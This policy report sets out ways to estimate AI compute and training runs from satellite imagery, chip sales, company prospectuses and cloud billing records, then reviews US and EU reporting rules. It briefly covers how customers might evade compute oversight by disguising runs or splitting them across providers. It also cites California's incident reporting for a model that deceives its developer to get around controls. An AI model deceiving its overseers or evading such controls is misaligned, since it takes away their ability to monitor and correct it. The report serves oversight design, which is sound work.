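At Colossus 2, the chips described in SpaceX's filing implied about 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and its generating equipment about 900. The lowest figure is only about 10% below the highest.

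Epoch AI's cooling model gives estimates between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure at sites where one is available. The 80% range for IT power is a factor of 1.4 either way, so for a site listed at 100 megawatts it runs from roughly 71 to 140 megawatts. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the comparison figures, so it may be less accurate at a new site with an unfamiliar design. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

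Misidentifying the cooling system can cause a much bigger error. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin cools its chips with water in a closed loop. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet across, that cool the water before it returns to the building. Epoch AI first mistook this equipment for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers realised this was far too much for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the one operating building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the first figure.

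A grid record might have made that mistake harder to catch. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft demand in the same town in 2026. Someone could have taken the agreement between the two numbers as confirmation without noticing that the grid operator's number covered everything Microsoft planned there, while the other was for a single building.

Changes to the cooling equipment can also change the estimate when the number of chips has not changed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lowered its estimate for SpaceX's older Memphis site from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 in September 2025, when contractors were replacing chillers with cooling towers and a new substation was not yet connected. It restored the higher figure in November, and the chips had probably stayed in the building throughout.

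The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a second assessment of the same techniques, by a trained imagery analyst. The analyst had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the assessment isn't fully independent. The study uses one site to follow construction and another to identify equipment.

Satellite images were a better guide than company statements to construction progress at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken on April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December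 2026.

The second site was Colossus 1, where the analyst looked at the substations. The city utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them. Another looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could supply a similar amount. The utility's later plans for an extra 150 megawatts roughly matched this estimate. The cooling equipment was less informative, giving a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, against a published capacity of 300.

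According to the study, satellite images are valuable for checking construction and visible equipment, but not for measuring compute. An image shows how many fans a site has but not how fast they turn, and a nearby substation may serve a different customer. The analyst also doubts that anyone could reliably find large data centers from images without already knowing roughly where to look. Epoch AI's success in Mississippi is consistent with this, since its researchers already knew the county.

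### Coverage and blind spots

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The share was about 15% when the database opened in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September 2026. Epoch AI calculates the share by comparing the total for the sites in its database with a sales-based estimate of all the AI chips in the world.

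The 46% is a worldwide figure. The total includes chips in every country, and the database includes foreign sites, for which Epoch AI accepts a smaller minimum size. A US percentage would require separate totals for American chips inside and outside the database. Suppose that 90% of the compute in the database is in the United States. The database would then cover about 55% of US compute if the country has 75% of the world's AI compute, or 69% if it has 60%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a US share of about 75% in an older dataset, but it estimates that the dataset captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

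Much of the missing compute may be in smaller data centers. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and acknowledges that the many below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 large US data centers that were operating in 2024 and 2025. Their average capacity was 40 megawatts, while the sites in Epoch AI's database average about 160 megawatts of IT power. Many of the 403 probably do little AI work, but an investigator can't tell which ones from their size. A small data center may also occupy part of an existing office or industrial building, with none of the usual equipment visible.

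Some large data centers have no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, so its researchers need other evidence. They expect the design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space. For now, this gap in the model matters because Amazon is a major supplier of compute to Anthropic.

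Satellite images also show little about who is using the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the compute at Colossus 1. In mid-June Epoch AI found no major changes at the site since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Outsiders knew about the new tenant because Anthropic announced it, but other rental agreements are often secret. Even where Epoch AI knows the user, it may not know what share of the site that company has.

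### What meters and inspectors could add

A government could fill many of these gaps if it had the legal power to read meters and enter buildings. Utilities' customer records would help it find the sites, which is the first step. A list of every customer drawing more than 10 megawatts, for example, would include data centers that journalists had not reported and satellite analysts would not recognise, although officials would still have to tell them apart from factories.

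Electricity readings would also show when a building had started operating, which Epoch AI now has to judge partly from parked cars. They would measure actual consumption, which is usually well below capacity. Officials would need readings from on-site generators as well as the grid connection. Ideally, the computers would also have a separate meter, so that officials wouldn't have to guess the cooling overhead.

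Electricity readings could lower the upper estimate of a training run's size. If the computers at the Omaha site drew their full 237 megawatts for 100 days, they would use about 569,000 megawatt-hours. A reading of half that amount would rule out the whole site having run at full power throughout. A high reading would be less informative, since the chips could have been running any kind of work.

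Thermal images can partly substitute for an electricity meter. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests using them to look for heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations, and notes that SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The study did not test the method on data centers.

Inspectors inside the building could identify the type of chip, the main difficulty at Omaha, by reading the model numbers. They could also count the servers and the empty racks. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI reduces its estimate for one future building at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus to about 76% of capacity, the reported share of racks in use in the area. Inspectors could count chips just as easily in Amazon's buildings, which don't have fans outside. They would have to return periodically, because owners add and replace chips.

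They could also examine the network. A single large training run needs fast connections between its chips, so 199,000 H100-equivalents can support a larger run if they form one computer than if they form several separate ones. If Omaha's three buildings had no suitable link between them, the largest training run Google could do there in 100 days would fall from 1.2×10^27 FLOP to about 6.6×10^26, the ceiling for Building 3 alone.

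## Chip sales and financial filings

Researchers can also count AI chips using the accounts of the companies that sell them, which cover chips in buildings that nobody has found on satellite images. The accounts contain much less information about where the chips went or who uses them.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, but the company seldom publishes how many it has sold. It does report its revenue every quarter, including a figure for "compute", which is mostly AI chips and servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* turns this revenue into a number of chips:

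chips sold = compute revenue × chip model's share of revenue ÷ average price

Estimates of each chip's share of Nvidia's revenue come mainly from what its executives tell investors, and chip prices come from press reports and analysts. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion in revenue from its new Blackwell generation. Epoch AI puts the price of the main Blackwell product at $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which implies that Nvidia shipped between 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

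Prices are a weak point in this method because large customers negotiate discounts, and a reported price may be for a bare chip or for its share of a complete server. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had earned about $126 billion from its previous generation of chips, Hopper, by October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on these estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI's model had given 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. Both are good results for an outside estimate.

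Epoch AI needs different methods for Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers. Google gets its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's remarks to investors and divides them by an estimated price per chip. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies on one disclosure from Amazon, some analysts' estimates and the size of known data centers. It has the least confidence in the Amazon figures and the most in Nvidia's. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

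Estimates of chip production can also be checked against the supply of components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes calculating how much memory and advanced packaging the estimated chips would have needed, then comparing the result with analysts' estimates of supply. The check is only partly independent, because any error in Epoch AI's own chip counts carries through to the calculation. But it would expose a chip count that required more memory than factories had made.

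Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Getting the chips running in a data center can then take weeks or months.

### Buyers, owners, operators and users

A chip's owner, the operator of its data center and its user can be three different companies. The company that buys the chip from Nvidia is often a fourth, a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. The owner may be a joint venture or a company that investors set up for one project, as at some of the data centers built by xAI, now part of SpaceX.

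Nvidia's published accounts contain little information even about its buyers. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia attributed 39% of its revenue to two direct customers, which it called Customer A and Customer B. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when it depends heavily on one customer, but not to name that customer.

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data center revenue. It divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the results with what each company reports spending on equipment and buildings. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for 9% each.

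Estimates of chip purchases can rest on thin evidence. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024. Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000, about 50% more, but it never confirmed whether it did.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Google owns the most, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these H100 equivalents (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). These totals include chips in other countries because Epoch AI does not track where each company keeps its chips.

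The companies that use the most compute for advanced AI are often not the owners. For its estimates of users, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) works from power capacity and spending when a developer has not disclosed its chips. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
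| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

An official who assumed that Google DeepMind had all of Google's chips would overstate its compute about threefold, because Google rents many of them to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. The range of estimates for DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among these uses. SpaceXAI, whose main data centers are the best known to outsiders, has the narrowest range.

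The OpenAI estimate relies on the company's unusual disclosure of its total power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the same period, while its power grew only nine- or tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. An estimate based on power alone would have missed almost half of the growth.

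### No register of domestic sales

A company that wants to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates must apply to the US Commerce Department for a licence and identify who will use them. It can sell the same chips to a data center in Virginia without a licence, and the federal government appears to keep no register of such sales.

Export rules produce some information about the domestic market. Companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the exports will not reduce the supply for American customers. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule also limits sales to China to half the volume that US customers buy. To apply that limit, the department needs at least a national total of H200 purchases, but that total would not identify any AI company.

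Customs records are more specific than financial filings. Factories in Taiwan and Mexico assemble many of the servers that go into American data centers, and the importer must declare the servers' value and the company due to receive them. But that company may be a server maker or distributor, and a later sale inside the country creates no customs record.

Some counties have better records because they tax computer equipment. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, equipment owners file annual returns giving the cost of their equipment and the year they bought it. Dividing the cost by a typical server price per chip would give a rough number of chips. But state law keeps the returns confidential, and they identify the equipment's owner, which may be a cloud company renting it to someone else.

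Congress has considered several bills on chip security, but the main ones concern exports. The Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling to China, would, as introduced in May 2025, require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. The Commerce Department could keep a record of where exported chips are and who is using them. Manufacturers might find it easier to put the same technology in every chip, but the bill would not require anyone to report the location of a chip that stayed in the United States.

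The GAIN AI Act would have come closer to the domestic market by making exporters certify that American customers had the first chance to buy. The Senate included it in a defence bill in 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version. Even if it had passed, officials would have learned more about unfilled American orders than about chips already in use.

The government could set up a domestic register of chips without tracking technology. Nvidia and the server makers already know what they sold and to whom, so the government could require them to report large sales and require owners to report resales. Officials would then know who owned the chips, but they would still need rental contracts to find out who was using them.

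### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

Some of those rental contracts become public when a company sells shares. Before listing on a US stock market, a company must describe its business, important contracts and risks in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release.

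SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes agreements under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to rent computing capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The payments would be lower in May and June 2026, while capacity was being added. Anthropic had already announced that it was renting Colossus 1, but the prospectus disclosed the payments, which officials could use to estimate the size of the deal.

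$1.25 billion would rent 570,000 to 1.14 million H100s for a month at $1.50 to $3 per hour each, a range that Denain and Wu use for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has only about 276,000 H100-equivalents, so Anthropic must have been getting substantial capacity at Colossus 2, paying far more than those prices, or both. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $6.20 per hour for each H100-equivalent.

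The contract also shows why officials should not treat a commitment as certain. Three years of payments would total about $45 billion, but either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The relationship instead grew. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic made a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

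SpaceX also disclosed in the prospectus that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Officials usually can't get an unreleased model's name or training site from permits or chip sales.

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and updated it on November 2 with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the amendment, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that was for Google's cloud.

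A week earlier, Forlini had reported total commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, the sum of two groups of contracts. The October filing had left the overall total blank. Google's part rose by only about $7 billion between the two filings, so most of the apparent jump probably came from counting more kinds of commitment.

A further amendment on November 10 raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion, of which only $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total is a poor guide to Anthropic's present compute because the payments extend over almost two decades.

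The 12-month figure is more useful. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to the research company Sacra, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. The payments due within 12 months are about 1.8 times that. If the payments are roughly proportional to the capacity Anthropic receives, its compute should grow substantially over the year, although some contracts charge for capacity even if Anthropic does not use it.

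Past spending can also mislead. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, when its compute expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). But its compute may not have grown as much as its spending, because the third-quarter costs included $5 billion for short-term rentals, which are significantly more expensive than multi-year contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

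The expense figure also does not separate research from serving customers, so officials can't use it as a measure of spending on either. Sacra points out that it covers more than the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI had to rely on press reports about Anthropic's projections to divide the company's 2025 spending into research compute and other compute.

The most direct evidence of capability in Anthropic's filing is a risk warning, not a spending figure. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in the November 2 amendment that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Lawyers tend to draft such warnings broadly, and this one is not a test result. Still, it comes from people who can use the unreleased models, and an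 official could reasonably ask Anthropic for the estimates behind it.

Suppliers' filings are less helpful when the customer is a small part of a large business. SpaceX itemised its deal with Anthropic, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that Google and Amazon include theirs in larger totals. Amazon's quarterly report does mention a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute. If Amazon reported how much of the facility had become available, officials could roughly estimate how much of the promised compute it had delivered.

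Other contracts do not name the tenant. In August 2026, Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed AI lab in a deal with a company called Volta. Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters confirmed the deal but not the customer, according to Forkast.

The SEC may have information before the public does. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, almost five months before it published one. Companies can black out sensitive terms in the contracts they publish, but SEC staff can ask for the full text. But Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company that worries the America First Policy Institute, has no publicly traded shares and does not have to file a prospectus. A private company that raises money may have to file a short notice called Form D, which includes the amount raised but nothing about the company's compute.

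### From a research budget to a training run

Officials who learn how much a company spends on research compute would make a large error if they converted the whole amount into FLOP and treated it as one training run, as Denain and Wu's study of final training runs shows.

Denain and Wu took the research spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the prospectuses they filed in Hong Kong. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. The researchers compared this spending with the models each company released over a year-long period starting one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. They then estimated the cost of each final run:

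cost = C ÷ (P × u × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

As before, C is the training compute, P is the peak speed of a chip and u is the utilisation. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a range of results.

The OpenAI figures rest on weaker evidence. OpenAI had not published its accounts, so Epoch AI used press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. These gave $3 billion for training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion as that year's share of a research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

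Most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the cost of that run from the number of H100s used (40,000 to 100,000) and its length (90 to 165 days). The middle of those ranges, at about $2.10 per H100 per hour, gives roughly $390 million.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Error from treating all of it as final runs |
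|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 times too high |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 times too high |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 times too high |

The shares combine the final runs of all the models a company released in the period, so the error for any single model is larger. Treating OpenAI's $5 billion as one run would overstate the cost of GPT-4.5 by a factor of about 13. Using OpenAI's total compute spending, which included another $1.8 billion for inference, would increase the error further.

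Officials can't correct for this by dividing every research budget by ten. The MiniMax share depends heavily on a video model called Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3% because its reported spending leaves out research on computers it owned.

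The shares would also be higher if measured in operations instead of dollars, because experiments keep chips less busy. If chip utilisation in OpenAI's other research were half that of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of operations rather than 9.6%. Denain and Wu did not measure the difference in utilisation, so the 18% is only an illustration.

Unreleased models are a further problem because Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models. If OpenAI had finished a powerful model in 2024 and kept it for internal use, its training cost would be in the other 90%.

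## Cloud providers' records and compute reporting rules

If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider's records come much closer to showing individual training runs than the company's own accounts, which do not divide its research budget by run. The provider has to know which customer is using which machines, and for how long, to send a bill.

The main study of these records is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It examines the privacy policies of large and small providers and draws on six interviews with commercial ones. It uses "compute provider" for any company that makes large amounts of computing available for AI, including one that supplies only its own staff.

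### What a provider can see

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers already keep it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Legal name, billing address, bank details, network addresses | Yes | Often, unless the provider checks |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by making the job less efficient |
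| Chip readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, by making the job less efficient |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

The provider also knows the network layout, which outsiders can't see at sites such as Omaha, and knows which connected machines each customer has reserved.

Chip readings are the least dependable of these records. Some customers rent bare servers and install all the software themselves, which can leave the provider without these readings, though it still controls the network and can measure the power. Detailed readings may also disappear quickly, since providers keep records only as long as the law or their own business requires. Federal law lets officials order a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the order once, while they seek legal authority to see them.

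### From a bill to a training run

Heim and colleagues rated record keeping "highly feasible" because providers already do it. They were more cautious about identity checks, which they thought would probably work if providers were thorough. A customer can give a false name or use a shell company, so they suggested following the example of banks, which investigate the real owners of their riskier clients. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so the checks would cost little.

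Customers who sublet their computing capacity are a bigger problem than customers who give false names. If the customer is another cloud company, officials would have to trace the chain of contracts to the final user.

The next task is workload classification, or working out whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for large-scale inference and for pre-training, the long first stage of training. The simplest method uses only the customer's order. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

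Cluster and chip readings allow a finer judgement. The researchers expect a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between servers, and exchange little data with the internet. They propose that a provider record readings from known jobs on each type of cluster it rents out, and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. The provider would then ask large customers what they were doing, compare their answers with the readings, and investigate doubtful cases. Classifiers have done well in experiments on smaller machines, though under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial cloud.

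These patterns also change with training methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, so part of a training run can look like a service answering users. A cloud customer could also disguise a run deliberately, but this would waste expensive chip time.

Compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a customer has performed, is easier. Heim and colleagues considered it feasible with existing data, and it works even when the provider can't classify the job. The provider can apply the hardware formula for training compute to its billing records. If it has chip readings, it can use measured utilisation instead of assuming a value.

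Suppose a customer reserves 40,000 H100s on one network for 60 days. At 16-bit precision and 20–60% utilisation, the chips would perform between 4.1×10^25 and 1.2×10^26 operations. Several laws apply only above 10^26 operations, which falls within that range, so the bill alone would not show whether the customer had crossed the threshold. If chip readings showed an average utilisation of 38%, the total would be 7.9×10^25, below the threshold.

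The provider has to choose the right measure of chip use. Nvidia's standard "GPU utilization" figure is the share of time in which a chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100% while doing arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. The assumed chip speed also matters. Heim and colleagues wrote that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough.

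Even an exact total gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, and a developer may divide one project among several providers. Heim and colleagues treat this division mainly as a way to evade the rules, and argue that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep a next-generation model below a well-chosen threshold. But OpenAI and Anthropic already use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons, so officials would need records from all of a company's providers to estimate its total.

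The last task is to verify details of the job, such as which data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not do this without seeing the customer's code or data. They thought "confidential computing" might help, because it uses a protected area of a chip to prove something about a program without revealing the rest of it. The H100 has such an area, but nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose when they wrote.

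Provider records add a good deal to power and chip records. They can identify the user, show when a large job started and stopped, and often show what kind of job it was. An official might learn that a company had finished a three-month run in March and had released nothing since. They would not show whether the run had worked, because a breakthrough and a failure of the same size would produce much the same bill.

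Storage records might help estimate the model's size. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a copy containing only the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The estimate would be rough because many training copies also include other data several times that size. The model's size would still be weak evidence of what it could do.

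### Companies that own their data centers

Google, Meta and SpaceX train models on their own chips, so no outside provider keeps an independent record. Their engineers still need logs to share the machines among teams and find faults, and these logs are probably better than a cloud provider's because they can include project names. But they are hard to trust. Heim and colleagues point out that when the developer and the provider are the same company, or close partners, both gain from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report.

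They suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections, a register of chip sales, and perhaps licences for providers that depend on honest reporting.

Electricity readings would provide another check, because a company can leave a training run out of the logs it gives officials but can't easily keep the run's electricity use off the utility's meter. If the logs showed Google's Omaha computers half idle while the meter showed them at full power, Google would have to explain the difference. A company that labelled the run as inference would be harder to catch.

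Close partnerships fall in between. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with compute and have invested in it. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and has less reason to protect Anthropic's secrets, but it has a strong reason to keep such a large customer happy.

### How US officials could get the records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids cloud providers and other companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving a government body records about a customer, with a few exceptions. A provider may disclose records if the customer consents, in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or to protect its own rights and property. A suspicion that a customer has built a powerful model would not normally be enough. The simplest way for a provider to share records voluntarily is to ask the AI company for its consent.

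The act may not cover the largest deals. When SpaceX leases the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic under a negotiated contract, a court might decide that SpaceX is not offering a service to the public. SpaceX could then voluntarily disclose its records without violating the act, though doing so might breach the contract.

If nobody volunteers, the legal route depends on the type of record:

| What officials want | What they need |
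|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, types of service, means of payment | Subpoena |
| Other usage records, such as power draw and chip readings | Court order or warrant |
| Code, training data or the model itself | In practice, a warrant |

To get the court order, officials must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. A warrant requires probable cause. The act allows officials to get some stored content without probable cause, but the Justice Department has generally sought warrants for content since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needed one for a customer's emails. Training a powerful model in secret is not a federal crime, so officials would have to suspect a crime such as an export violation or investor fraud.

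A subpoena is easier to get, and the list of services a customer used might well show that it had rented a large AI cluster. But an agency can issue one only for purposes that Congress has authorised, and no statute gives an agency general power to investigate AI capability.

Officials can avoid many of these limits by sending their demand to the AI company itself. The company has copies of its bills and knows what it was training. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers disclose about their customers, but it does not excuse a company from answering questions about its own work.

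The Federal Trade Commission made a demand of this kind in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and cloud partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it require reports from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. Because the order went to only five companies, it did not need the White House review that the Energy Information Administration's survey must pass, which applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The commission was studying competition, and its staff published a report a year later. The commission could ask about chips and training runs if it could connect the questions to its duties, though it may not publish trade secrets.

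The Commerce Department's power under section 705 of the Defense Production Act fits the purpose better. It allows the department to conduct compulsory surveys of industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prospect of prison might deter its executives. Congress's 2018 renewal of most of the act ran only until September 30, 2025, so a survey in late 2026 would depend on a later extension.

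Heim and colleagues thought this power was not enough for continuous oversight, because it does not create a permanent reporting channel or a clear way to check reports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broader powers over transactions with foreigners, but these would not apply to an American developer that rents American chips.

### The 10^26 threshold and its repeal

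The Biden administration combined the last two powers in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have to describe the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

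The order also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with fast connections between machines and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. A third duty, based on the emergency powers act, would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

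The Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. In September, it proposed another that would have required quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. It had finalized neither when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order's rules were small compared with the controls Trump's administration later built.

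The 2023 order was more useful than its successor to a government interested in unreleased models, because developers had to report when they planned a training run, whether or not they intended to release the model. The order's weakness was that domestic developers reported on themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to keep records on these developers too, so that someone could check their reports.

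The threshold of 10^26 operations once covered only future models, but it now covers any serious attempt at a leading model. At 35% utilisation, Google's Omaha site could perform that many operations in less than nine days.

### Duties in late 2026

| Rule | Models covered | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers |
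| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Sometimes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking ability | Voluntary | Only if the company offers it |

California's SB 53 is the most useful of these laws for learning about internal models. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report certain serious incidents within 15 days, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls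 in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

The summaries could contain better evidence of capability than any bill or meter reading, but the company writes them and decides what to assess. SB 53 does not require the company to report how much compute it used, and gives cloud providers no role in checking. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

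The revenue test leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence sells no product, so it probably earns far less than $500 million a year. Even if it trained a model well above 10^26 FLOP, it would not have to send California a summary of risks from internal use, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes no duties until 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 could affect both laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would temporarily override some state AI laws.

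The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive well before the model's release. The developer must also keep technical documents that record the training compute, training time and energy used, and give them to the Commission on request.

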